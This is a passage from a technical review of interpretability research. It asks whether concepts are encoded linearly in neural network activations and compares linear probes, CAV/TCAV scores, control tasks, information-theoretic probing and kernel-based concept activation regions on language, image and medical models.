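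If the argument holds, linearity should depend more on what a model predicts than on its design. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on language models, mentions a theorem to this effect. Under certain conditions, models that assign the same next-token probabilities either all have such linear properties or all lack them.

### Why earlier layers might use directions

Elhage and colleagues gave a reason to expect linear encoding that applies to every layer. A neuron starts with a weighted sum, so it can pick out a feature in one step if the feature is a direction. A feature in any other form takes more steps. It is unclear how much this difference matters. The exclusive-or pattern requires one extra ReLU neuron in an additional layer, which isn't much for a large network. Lee and colleagues call the idea that networks tend to encode features in forms that take little computation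 to retrieve largely speculative.

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that the architecture of transformers, the networks behind current language models, makes linear structure necessary. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. The output layer multiplies this total by a matrix, and so does the part of each attention layer that copies information between positions in the text. Saurez, Lee and Har prove that if a feature occurs in more than one context and a linear function can recover it from the result of such a multiplication, then the relevant part of the activations lies in the same subspace in all contexts.

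The theorem is correct but assumes most of what is in dispute. If w·h gives the value of the feature in every context, then the relevant subspace is the line along w. But a linear connection doesn't ensure that a given concept has such a w, because a matrix can transmit curved patterns as well as flat ones. For example, if the activations hold an exclusive-or pattern, an attention layer can copy them unchanged to another position, where a later layer decodes the pattern with its ReLUs.

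An experiment by Saurez and colleagues does support the view that the output layer plays a role in linear encoding. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, but replaced the usual linear output layer with a small non-linear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations got about 20%. In some runs with other random starting weights, the model arranged the numbers on a circle, and the linear probe also succeeded. Linear structure can therefore arise when a non-linear network reads the activations, but it isn't required. This counts against extending the output-layer argument to the middle of a network, because every middle layer is also followed by non-linear layers.

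Training a network on many tasks can also lead to linear encoding. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) considers networks that must classify noisy observations of D hidden quantities, where each task has a flat boundary. An optimal network's output is its confidence in the classification, which depends on the distance from the boundary. If the output is a sigmoid of a weighted sum of activations, that sum must track the distance. With two hidden quantities and two boundaries that aren't parallel, the two distances give linear equations that can be solved for the quantities, so both quantities are approximately linear in the activations. In general, D tasks are enough if their boundaries have sufficiently different directions. The argument again depends on computing the output from a weighted sum of activations, and it covers only quantities that the network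 must estimate to perform the tasks.

### More features than dimensions

Even if a network stores its features as directions, a linear function may not be able to read them. Roe and Goldstein note that the toy model of Elhage and colleagues stored five features in two dimensions. To check this case by hand, we can place five directions, v₀ to v₄, in a plane, 72 degrees apart, and let the activations be the sum of the directions of the features present.

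If only one feature is present, the reading along its own direction is 1, the readings along the two neighbouring directions are 0.31, and the other two are −0.81. A threshold of 0.5 then classifies all five features correctly. If v₁ and v₃ are both present, their sum is 0.62·v₂, which lies on the line between the origin, where no feature is present, and v₂, where only feature v₂ is present. Feature v₁ is therefore absent at both ends of that line and present at a point in between. No flat boundary can produce this pattern, so no linear concept function for v₁ is right in all three cases, even though the features are stored linearly. A non-linear function can be right for all 16 possible combinations of at most two features, because each combination gives a different activation.

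Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, worked out how much this matters at scale. Let d be the number of activations, m the number of features, and k the largest number of features present in any one input. Storage is linear, and zᵢ, the strength of feature i, lies between −1 and 1. A linear readout succeeds if every feature has a probe vector bᵢ for which bᵢ·h is within ε of zᵢ, for every allowed input. Up to constant factors, the number of activations needed is as follows:

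- With non-linear readout, d of the order of k·log(m/k) is enough. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a signal from few measurements. Among all the lists of strengths that would produce the observed activations, the method picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, and the recovery is exact.
- With linear readout, d of the order of k²·log m is enough, and at least the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k) is necessary, for a fixed tolerance ε that isn't extremely small.

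The proof that linear readout can work also shows roughly how many dimensions are enough. Random directions with every entry +1/√d or −1/√d can have all pairwise dot products below ε/k in size when d ≈ 4k²·ln(m)/ε². Together, k features then disturb a reading by less than ε. The last column below uses this formula. The three columns before it omit unknown constants, so only their growth from row to row is meaningful.

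| Features present (k), of m = 1,000,000 | Non-linear readout, k·ln(m/k) | Linear, necessary, k²·ln(m/k)/ln k | Linear, sufficient, k²·ln m | Activations that suffice for linear readout, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 | 190 | 345 | 5,500 |
| 10 | 115 | 500 | 1,382 | 22,100 |
| 20 | 216 | 1,445 | 5,526 | 88,400 |

Raising the number of features, m, to a billion while keeping k = 10 present at once takes 33,200 activations, so a thousand times as many features need one and a half times as many activations. Doubling k takes four times as many activations with the linear construction, but less than twice as many with non-linear readout. Garg and colleagues also proved that adding a threshold or a ReLU to the linear probe doesn't help, because the boundary stays flat under any steadily increasing function of b·h.

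These bounds have to hold for the worst combination of features. With 4,096 activations, the formula guarantees linear readout of a million features only if at most four are present. On a typical input, the errors are much smaller because the disturbances have random signs and largely cancel. With 100 features present at full strength, the typical error of a reading is √(100/4,096) ≈ 0.16, so a threshold of 0.5 gives a false alarm for a given absent feature on fewer than one in a thousand inputs. A single probe would therefore look nearly perfect in a test, but reading all million features at once would produce about 700 false alarms per input.

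The direction that stores a feature can also differ from the probe direction that reads it. Suppose "cat" is stored along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). The probe (1, −1) reads "cat" exactly because it is at right angles to the storage direction for "happy", and the probe (0, 1) reads "happy". A CAV is a probe direction, so a step along it can change other features. In this example, adding (1, −1) raises "cat" by 2 but lowers "happy" by 1. Garg and colleagues showed that a feature's storage and probe directions can even be almost at right angles, although this requires long vectors. If all the vectors have length close to 1, the two directions nearly coincide.

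### Tigers, zebras, lions and cows

These results all concern features that a network stores or concepts that its outputs express, but a person's concept may be neither. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) illustrates this with an image classifier for tigers, lions, cows and zebras. The classifier's output layer is linear, so to succeed it must make the four classes linearly separable at the layer before. It isn't trained on labels for stripes, which tigers and zebras share, so its training doesn't similarly require it to separate striped animals from plain ones.

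They give no coordinates, but two activations, h₁ and h₂, are enough for an example. Tigers can be at (1, 1), lions at (1, −1), cows at (−1, 1) and zebras at (−1, −1), with the score for each class equal to the dot product of the activations and that class's point. A tiger then scores 2 for tiger, 0 for lion and cow, and −2 for zebra, and each of the other animals also scores highest for its own class. The two striped animals are at diagonally opposite corners, which is the exclusive-or pattern, so a linear function can correctly classify at most three of the four animals as striped or not, while the product h₁h₂ classifies all four correctly.

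If the cows and zebras trade places, the classifier works exactly as well, but now h₂ > 0 picks out the striped animals. Class accuracy therefore reveals nothing about whether stripes are linear. With a third activation there is yet another possibility:

| Arrangement | Tiger | Lion | Zebra | Cow | Linear function for stripes | Cosine between "tiger − lion" and "zebra − cow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
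| Crossed square | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) | none | −1 |
| Simplex | (1, 1, 1) | (1, −1, −1) | (−1, −1, 1) | (−1, 1, −1) | h₃ | 0 |
| Aligned square | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | h₂ | 1 |

The simplex matters because trained classifiers tend towards it. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan and colleagues (2020) found that late in training, the last-layer activations of each class gather around their average, and these averages move as far apart as they can. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) states that in the end state, K classes occupy K − 1 dimensions, and any two class vectors, scaled to length one, have a dot product of −1/(K − 1).

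In such an arrangement, every concept that groups whole classes is linear. If w is the sum of the vectors of the n classes that have the concept, then w·h is (K − n)/(K − 1) for those classes and −n/(K − 1) for the rest. For stripes, these values are 2/3 and −2/3. Crabbé and van der Schaar's argument therefore fails at the last layer of a fully collapsed classifier.

It still applies in other cases. A simplex needs K − 1 dimensions, and language models have far more tokens than activations per layer, so a simplex with one corner per token does not fit. *Beyond Neural Collapse* cites work in which the simplex is no longer the best solution once training favours fewer dimensions. Earlier layers need not collapse. Under full collapse, a concept that varies within a class, such as whether a zebra is lying down, disappears from the last layer, so no concept function, linear or non-linear, could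 recover it there.

What decides which arrangement a network learns? Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solved this exactly for a simple case, a network with one hidden layer and no non-linear functions. Their example has two shapes in two colours, but stripes and animal family (cat or hoofed) work the same way. Their measure α is the cosine in the last column of the table, and at the end of training it is

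α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

Here νₓ is the variation in the inputs between the crossed groups (tigers and cows versus lions and zebras), divided by the variation between striped and plain animals. ν_y is the same ratio for the labels. If the labels give stripes and family separately, ν_y is 0 and α is 1, regardless of the images. If each animal has its own label, the labels vary equally across all groupings, so ν_y is 1 and α depends only on the images. In that case, if the images vary four times as much between striped and plain animals as between the crossed groups, νₓ is 1/4 and α is 1/3. If they vary four times as much between the crossed groups instead, α is −1/3.

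Even if stripes are linearly separable, as in the simplex, a low α makes the probe less accurate on new animals. Suppose an analyst fits the probe on tigers and lions only and then applies it to zebras and cows. If the striped and plain averages lie four standard deviations apart, the formula of Yang and colleagues gives an error of about 2% for α = 1, 25% for α = 1/3, and 50% for α = 0.

Yang and colleagues proved that, in very wide networks, applying ReLU or one other common type of non-linear function lowers α further, multiplying it by a factor between 0 and 1. They checked this on the language model Gemma 4 E2B, using 18 concepts defined by word pairs in two languages, such as "man" and "hombre". When they removed the non-linear function from the last block, α rose for all 18 concepts. Probes transferred at least as well for 17 of them, but the average gain in accuracy was only about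 one percentage point.

### Proofs for the last layer, evidence from the middle

Lee and colleagues noticed that the theory and the experiments are about different layers. Park, Jiang and their co-authors start from the softmax formula, which describes only the last layer, but experiments on language models usually find the clearest linear structure around the middle layers. Probing and steering for sentiment work best there and get worse towards the output. A study of six properties, including hallucination, sycophancy and truthfulness, got its best results at layer 15 of 28. Among the published counterexamples, non-linear encodings turned up most often in the last layer.

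Some of the mismatch may arise because the proofs and experiments concern different concepts. The proofs concern properties of the next token, such as whether it will be "king" or "queen", while most experiments probe properties of the text so far, such as whether a review is positive. Just before its output, a model may no longer need properties of the earlier text in a convenient form. This would fit Skean and colleagues' explanation, summarised in *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), that the final layers become overly specialised in the pretraining task. That explains why middle layers hold more useful information, but Lee and colleagues regard it as an open problem why the information there is more often linear.

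The theory of Yang and colleagues extends to hidden layers, but in it α can't peak in a middle layer. In their deep linear networks, arctanh α changes by equal steps from the inputs to the last hidden layer, so α either rises throughout or falls throughout. If α is 0.2 for the inputs and 0.8 for the labels, the last hidden layer reaches 0.57 in a network with one hidden layer and 0.73 in a network with four. In the image model DINOv3, α for shape increased with depth, which matches this pattern.

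The frequency of words in the training data may also affect whether a relation is encoded linearly. Lee and colleagues describe experiments by Merullo and co-authors in which a linear function of a middle layer's activations could map a country to its capital, but not a company to its chief executive. Pairs that often occurred together in the training text tended to have a linear relation, unlike rare pairs. It is unknown whether frequency causes the linearity.

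*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) proves that a transformer can parse sentences of a formal grammar so that a linear function plus a constant separates the different grammatical symbols, which are the concepts here, in its intermediate layers. This result applies to sentences with the same tree structure. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not whether ordinary training finds them.

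## What a comparison of simple and flexible probes can show

Proofs about simplified networks don't establish whether a given concept is linear at a given layer of a trained network. To test this, researchers fit a linear probe and a flexible probe to the same activations and compare their accuracy on held-out examples. If a small neural network gets 95% right and a linear probe 85%, the ten-point gap may overstate how badly the linear function underfits, because some of it may exist because the flexible probe computed the concept itself, and some because the linear probe had too few training examples. A gap of zero can also mislead, because both probes may have learned something that is only correlated with the concept.

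### Finding a concept or computing it

Suppose someone probes the raw pixels of photographs for "zebra". A linear probe does badly and a deep network does well, because a deep network trained on pixels is an image classifier. The gap is large only because the deep probe learned to recognise zebras itself. Hewitt and Liang pointed out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from any layer that preserves all the information in the input.

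They proposed to measure the problem with control tasks. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word in a sentence with one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun". For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave it to every occurrence of that word, so "dog" might count as a verb in every sentence. No language model could have learned these tags from text. A probe can succeed only by recognising the word from its activations and memorising the tag. They then defined

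selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Their second task was to find the word that each word grammatically depends on. In the control version, each vocabulary word was again randomly assigned one behavior, which was always to attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. They trained the probes on activations from the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, using 39,832 sentences. For the second task, which involves pairs of words, they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which computes a weighted sum of products of the two words' activations.

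| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | one hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | one hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Grammatical parent | bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Grammatical parent | one hidden layer, 1,000 units | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

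For parts of speech, a thousand hidden units add 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task. The extra capacity went almost entirely into memorising, so there is no sign of a non-linear encoding. On the second task, the flexible probe gains 3.3 points on the real labels and 10.6 on the random ones. The 3.3 points could come from non-linear structure in the activations or from memorising which words usually attach where, and selectivity can't distinguish between the two. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore treats low selectivity as a reason for doubt, not as proof that the concept is missing.

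Hewitt and Liang also tried several ways of limiting the flexible probes. Smaller hidden layers, a penalty on large weights, and fewer training sentences could all raise selectivity, although using fewer sentences greatly reduced accuracy on the second task. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular method at the time, did not reliably raise selectivity.

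Control tasks assume that activations can't encode random labels, so any success in predicting them must come from the probe's own learning. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a result that casts doubt on this assumption. Its method prompts the language model for the answer instead of training a classifier on the model's activations. It reached 74% accuracy on random part-of-speech tags, only 20 points below its accuracy on real ones, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison. Other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite.

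A control task also has to preserve any shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a language model's written-out reasoning would yield a correct answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC on one model and 0.26 on another. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, which is 0.5 for guessing.

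### Total and usable information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the premise that a good probe is a simple one. They took the goal of probing to be an estimate of the mutual information between a concept c and the activations h:

I(c; h) = H(c) − H(c | h)

Here H(c) is the uncertainty about the concept in bits, and H(c | h) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activations and can make perfect use of them. Nobody can compute the second term directly, but the average of −log₂ q(c | h) for any probe q is at least as large. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound:

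I(c; h) ≥ H(c) − average of −log₂ q(c | h)

The best probe gives the tightest bound, so on this view researchers should always choose the most accurate probe, however complex it is. They also objected to choosing probes by their selectivity. The ideal model for a control task is a lookup table, so this criterion favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language.

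The baseline was a second probe on fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence. In English, the initial uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. A probe on BERT, a language model that takes context into account, left 0.23 bits, and the fastText probe left 0.39. BERT thus added 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. In six of the eleven languages, the BERT probe left slightly more uncertainty than the fastText probe. BERT's activations determine the word, so they contain at least as much information about its part of speech as the fastText vector does, and the BERT probes must have failed to extract some of it.

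Pimentel and colleagues proved that if no two sentences produce the same activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about any concept as the sentences do. The same holds for an image network's activations and the pixels it receives. Mutual information therefore can't show what a network has achieved, and a perfect probe would reveal facts only about language. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract a concept, but they left others to define ease of extraction.

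Xu, Zhao and colleagues had just offered one in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). They fix in advance a family V of functions that the reader may use, and define

H_V(c | h) = the smallest average of −log₂ f(c | h) that any f in V achieves

I_V(h → c) = H_V(c) − H_V(c | h)

where H_V(c) is the same quantity for a reader who doesn't see the activations. If V contains every function, this is mutual information. If V contains linear functions and the error is squared distance, it is R² times the variance of the concept. They illustrate the idea with an encrypted message, which contains all the information in the original but almost none that an ordinary reader can use. Decrypting it creates usable information, whereas no processing can increase mutual information.

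With these definitions, the gap between two probes has a precise meaning:

I_flexible − I_linear = H_linear(c | h) − H_flexible(c | h)

For the exclusive-or pattern with four equally common corners, the best logistic regression probe has zero weights and gives every corner a probability of one half, so it extracts 0 bits, even though a line can reach 75% accuracy. A small neural network extracts the full bit. A linear probe one layer later also extracts the full bit if the probed network has made the pattern linearly separable there.

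Usable information still can't reveal whether the network or the probe did the work. Pixels also have far more usable information about zebras for a deep network than for a linear function. What it adds is a clear statement of what the analyst is comparing, and a bound on the error of the estimate. With N examples, log-probabilities between −B and B, and a probability of at least 1 − 2δ, the estimate is off by at most

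4R + 2B·√(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

The Rademacher complexity R measures how well the family can fit random labels on N examples. It usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so four times as many examples halve the bound. R is larger for flexible families, so the more flexible probe in a comparison usually needs more data.

### How many bits the labels take

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how easily labels can be extracted from activations, without limiting the probe beforehand. A sender has the activations and the labels, a receiver has only the activations, and the sender transmits the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message because the receiver can use it to predict most labels, but the bits needed to communicate the probe also count toward the total.

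Their online code pays for the probe indirectly. The sender transmits a first block of t₁ labels at full price, both sides train the same probe on them, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With K possible labels,

L = t₁·log₂ K − sum over later blocks of log₂ p(labels in the block | activations, probe trained on all earlier blocks)

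Suppose 100 yes-or-no labels are encoded in blocks of 10, 40 and 50. The first block takes 10 bits. If a probe trained on those 10 examples assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.8, the second block takes 40 × 0.322 = 12.9 bits. If the probe assigns 0.95 after training on 50 examples, the third block takes 3.7 bits, for a total of 26.6. A probe that still assigns 0.5 after 10 examples and reaches 0.8 after 50 needs 66.1 bits, even if it matches the first probe once trained on all 100.

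A second version, the variational code, charges for the weights directly:

L = KL(β‖α) − average over weights drawn from β of the sum of log₂ p(label | activations)

The two sides agree on a distribution α over the weights before training. Training produces a new distribution β, and KL(β‖α) is the number of bits needed to describe the change from α to β.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers. On ELMo's first layer, the probe's accuracy was 97.5% for real tags and 91.9% for random ones, but the variational code took 85,000 bits for the real tags and 470,000 for the random ones. On the word vectors below that layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%), but the random tags still took more bits (267,000 against 163,000). The online code was also shorter for the real tags in every layer.

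The same measure can compare a linear probe with a flexible one on the same labels. The flexible probe has more weights to encode, so its message is shorter only if the structure it finds saves more bits than the extra weights add. With few examples, a curved boundary may not save enough bits to make the message shorter, so the result depends on both the concept and the sample size.

### When a linear probe fits any labels

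So far the flexible probe has been the suspect, but a linear probe with more activations than examples can also fit labels that mean nothing. Cover's function-counting theorem of 1965 gives the number of ways to label p points that a flat boundary can reproduce. With m activations plus a constant, it is

C(p, m) = 2·[(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose m)]

provided the points are in general position, so that no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) retraces Cover's proof, which adds one point at a time. Every labelling that worked before still works with at least one label for the new point. It works with both labels if the boundary can pass exactly through the new point, and this condition costs one dimension. Hence C(p + 1, m) = C(p, m) + C(p, m − 1).

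Four points in a plane have 16 possible labellings, and the formula shows that a straight line can fit 2·(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of them. If the points are the corners of a square, the other two are the exclusive-or pattern and its reverse. Adding a third activation, so that the points no longer all lie in one plane, raises the count to 2·(1 + 3 + 3 + 1) = 16, so a flat boundary can fit every labelling, including exclusive-or.

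For 100 points, a flat boundary can reproduce about 2% of all labellings with 39 activations, exactly half with 49, 98% with 59, and all of them with 99 or more. Real activations may vary in fewer directions than there are activations. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) explains that the theorem then applies with the dimension of the subspace that contains the points.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, probed a late layer of ResNet50 for 148 kinds of object, such as "building", "dog" and "car". For each, they trained on 50 pictures that contained the object and 50 that did not. All 148 concepts were perfectly separable in training, but the average accuracy on 200 new pictures per concept was 81%.

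They then asked whether this accuracy comes from the concept itself. For "horse", they collected 50 pictures without horses that the first probe had wrongly labelled as containing one, and trained a second probe to tell these from other pictures without horses. Although their training pictures never contained the original concept, probes trained this way still detected it with an average accuracy of 74%. The average cosine between the first and second probes' directions was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which share a setting.

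The researchers conclude that probes rely heavily on things that accompany a concept, and that accuracy is a poor guide to whether a CAV represents it. The two numbers probably make this look somewhat stronger than it is. The false positives were selected because they score high along the first direction, so a probe trained on them would tend to recover that direction even if the direction represented horses well. But the researchers also generated pictures to show what each CAV responds to, and these independently support their conclusion. The CAV for "car" responded to road and vegetation, and the one for "building" often responded to the upper corners of the image, perhaps because sky tends to appear there. Alignment improved when they forced the probe to use the same weights at every position in the image, or trained it to match the object's outline. They fitted only linear probes, so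 their results don't show how much of the missing 19% a curved boundary would recover.

A linear probe can underfit the true relation and overfit the sample at the same time. Suppose a layer has 1,000 activations, the concept is present when h₁h₂ is positive, and the other 998 activations are noise. With 100 examples, a linear probe gets 100% right in training and about 50% on new inputs. With a million examples, its training accuracy also falls to about 50%. A flexible probe will probably do no better than chance on new inputs with 100 examples, and needs many more to learn the pattern. An analyst who stops at 100 examples will therefore probably see both probes fail with similar accuracy on new inputs, even though the activations completely determine the concept.

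### Stable directions and unstable scores

Overfitting also affects the explanation, because the fitted direction varies from one sample to the next. Using more comparison pictures makes the CAV more stable, but in Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments the variance of the TCAV score typically fell at first and then levelled off. They attribute this to inputs with a sensitivity near zero.

In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor and colleagues worked out the size of this effect for a single input. Let its true sensitivity be μ, and let the estimate vary around μ with standard deviation σ/√N, where N is the number of examples behind the CAV. The probability that the input counts as positive is then

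P = Φ(√N·μ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the variance of this yes-or-no vote is P(1 − P). If μ is exactly zero, P is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25 for any N, the highest possible value for a score between 0 and 1.

The usual remedy is to split the examples into s groups, fit a CAV to each and average the scores. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend this for stable scores, because the variance falls as 1/s. Schnoor and colleagues dispute it, because each CAV then rests on fewer examples. Their formulas suggest that the answer depends on the concept. Take σ = 1, N = 10,000 and ten groups of 1,000:

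| True sensitivity μ | Expected vote, one CAV | Variance | Expected vote, ten CAVs | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.025 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.022 | 0.74 | 0.019 |

Splitting makes the score of a neutral concept more stable. When a concept has a weak but real effect, however, splitting adds almost no stability and moves the expected vote much closer to "no effect".

Schnoor and colleagues replace the vote with the smooth function Φ(α·S), where S is the estimated sensitivity. With α = √N/σ, the result is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, assuming no prior expectation. A smaller α reproduces the split method's average from a single CAV, with no more variance. With either choice, a neutral concept's score does not converge. With α = √N/σ, it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however large the sample.

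The problem is most extreme near the output. In *E-TCAV*, Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) proved that if the rest of the network is only a weighted sum plus a constant, as it is after the last pooling layer of many image classifiers, all inputs have the same sensitivity. The TCAV score is then exactly 0 or exactly 1, and a small change in the CAV can switch it between the two. They attribute the usual variability of scores to the support vector machine that produces the CAV, and they reduced it by computing the CAV with a different formula. For yes-or-no labels, this amounts to subtracting the average activation of one group from that of the other. But a more stable CAV does not correct the TCAV score of a curved concept such as h², which stays at the wrong value of 2/3.

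### Diagnosing underfitting

Five checks narrow down what a gap between two probes means.

1. Give both probes the same training examples, the same layer and the same amount of tuning. A linear probe without a well-chosen penalty on large weights can overfit badly in a large layer, and the gap then looks like curvature. Start with a small flexible probe, since ten hidden units were enough for parts of speech. Choose all settings on a validation set and compare the probes on examples that played no part in the choice. Then count the examples on which the probes disagree. If the flexible probe alone is right on 14 of 200 and the linear probe alone on 6, the gap is four points, but a split at least this uneven happens by chance about one time in nine.
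2. Draw learning curves by training both probes on, say, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the examples. Plot training accuracy as well as held-out accuracy. When a linear probe has enough data, the two curves meet, and whatever error remains comes from its shape, from wrong labels or from information that the activations lack. A flexible probe that does better shows that at least part of this error comes from the shape.
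3. Repeat the fit with shuffled labels. After a complete shuffle, held-out accuracy should be at chance, and training accuracy shows how much each probe can memorise. Then assign random labels to whatever the probe might recognise, such as a word, a patient or a position in the text, and compute the selectivity of both probes.
4. Train the same flexible probe on the input alone, for example on pixels or on word vectors that ignore the sentence. The activations of an untrained copy of the network are another useful baseline.
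5. Test both probes on data of another kind, in which the usual companions of the concept are missing: cars indoors, or scans from a different hospital.

| Outcome | What it means |
|---|---|
| The flexible probe leads, the linear curves have met, and the lead survives the other checks | The linear concept function underfits. |
| The linear probe catches up as examples are added | The linear probe was overfitting, and a linear function may be enough. |
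| Both probes do equally well at every sample size | The flexible probe found no curvature, but both may rely on a companion of the concept. |
| Both are near chance and neither improves | The concept is absent, or neither family of functions suits it at this sample size. |
| Held-out accuracy is above chance after a complete shuffle | The evaluation has a fault, such as settings chosen on the test examples. |
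| The flexible probe gains as much on random labels per word or patient as on real ones | Memorising can explain the gap, which is then no evidence of curvature. |
| The flexible probe does as well on the input alone | The probe may be computing the concept itself, so its success is no evidence about the network. |
| The lead disappears on data of another kind | The flexible probe's advantage came from features specific to the original data. |
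| Both probes fail on data of another kind | The examples confounded the concept with something else, and the analyst needs better ones before asking about shape. |

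## Linear and non-linear concept functions compared on image and medical models

Two groups have built explanations on flexible concept functions and compared them with CAVs on trained networks. Crabbé and van der Schaar fit a kernel classifier to the activations, while Bai and colleagues retrain a copy of the network to predict the concept. Both found that the flexible function detects concepts more accurately. It is less clear whether the flexible function explains the network better, because both groups mostly scored their explanations against human descriptions of the images, which don't show how a network uses a concept.

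### Concept activation regions

In the tiger and zebra example, the striped animals formed two clusters at opposite corners of activation space. Crabbé and van der Schaar allow for such cases by assuming only that inputs with nearby activations usually agree on the concept. An analyst collects N inputs that have the concept and N that lack it, computes their activations at one layer, and defines a concept density at every point h:

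ρ(h) = (average of K(h, h⁺) over the positive examples) − (average of K(h, h⁻) over the negative examples)

K is a kernel similarity, usually exp(−γ‖h − h′‖²). The density is above zero where positive examples are closer or more numerous than negative ones, and below zero in the opposite case. It is near zero where the two balance or where no examples are nearby.

Suppose the stored examples are a tiger at (1, 1), a zebra at (−1, −1), a lion at (1, −1) and a cow at (−1, 1), with γ = 1. A new zebra at (−0.8, −0.9) has a similarity of 0.95 to the stored zebra and almost zero to the tiger, for an average of 0.48. Its average similarity to the lion and the cow is 0.03. The density is the difference between these averages, about 0.44, so the new animal counts as striped even though the tiger is far away. At the centre of the square, all four similarities are equal and the density is zero.

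The density requires a comparison with every stored example. To decide faster whether the concept is present, Crabbé and van der Schaar train a support vector classifier with the same kind of kernel, which keeps only the examples that shape the boundary and gives each its own weight. The points where this classifier answers yes form the concept activation region, or CAR. The score for a whole class is then

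TCAR score = (number of inputs in class k whose activations lie in the region) / (number of inputs in class k)

If the activations of 95 out of 100 tiger photographs fall in the "stripes" region, the TCAR score is 0.95.

A curved boundary has no single perpendicular direction, so this method has no CAV. Crabbé and van der Schaar define a local substitute, the gradient of the density ρ, which points in the direction where ρ increases fastest. This gradient can replace the CAV in the sensitivity S, but the TCAR score doesn't use it.

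### CAR on digits, heartbeats and birds

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the method on three networks. One recognises handwritten digits, with concepts such as "loop" and "vertical line". Another classifies heartbeats as normal or abnormal, with four types of abnormal beat as concepts. The third is Inception v3, an image classifier that they trained to recognise 200 bird species, with 112 visual attributes such as wing colour as concepts. For each concept, they trained a kernel classifier and a linear classifier on 200 positive and 200 negative examples, then tested both on a balanced set of 100 new examples. On the digits, accuracy stopped improving beyond about 200 positive and 200 negative examples.

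The kernel classifier was more accurate than the linear one in all three networks, and its lead grew in layers closer to the output. Crabbé and van der Schaar attribute this to the width of the layers, since a flat boundary separates points less easily in fewer dimensions. The last hidden layer has only five activations in the digit network and 32 in the heartbeat network. With 400 training examples in five dimensions, a linear classifier can overfit only slightly, so most of its errors there probably occur because its boundary is flat.

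The bird network differs from the others because its last hidden layer has 2,048 activations for 400 training examples, so a linear classifier that does badly on new birds may simply have overfitted. The kernel classifier averaged 93% at this layer. When the researchers repeated the test on the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50, the kernel classifier averaged 89% and the linear one 87%, each plus or minus a point. The kernel classifier's advantage was about two points, much smaller than in the other networks.

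Some of the remaining lead may come from how the classifiers were fitted. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained the linear classifier by stochastic gradient descent with one fixed learning rate, and the kernel classifier with a standard support vector machine solver. Wenkmann and Garreau note that a CAV depends on the randomness of such training as well as on the choice of examples.

The researchers then computed TCAR and TCAV scores at the last hidden layer for every pair of a class and a concept, and correlated both with the share of the class's inputs that have the concept according to human labels:

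| Network | TCAR | TCAV | Pairs of class and concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.00 | 0.60 | 40 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 | 8 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 | 22,400 |

TCAV associated American crows with yellow wings and did not associate the digit 2 with curvature. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that the networks had learned the concepts as intended, although TCAV suggested they had not.

But this measure favours TCAR, because the TCAR score estimates how common a concept is in a class, which is what the human labels record. A perfect concept classifier would reach a correlation of 1 on any network, regardless of how the network's later layers used the concept. The TCAV score instead estimates the share of inputs for which a small increase in the concept raises the class score. Suppose every photograph of a swan shows water, but the network recognises swans by their necks. A TCAR score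 of 1 for "water" and a TCAV score of about 0.5 would then both be correct.

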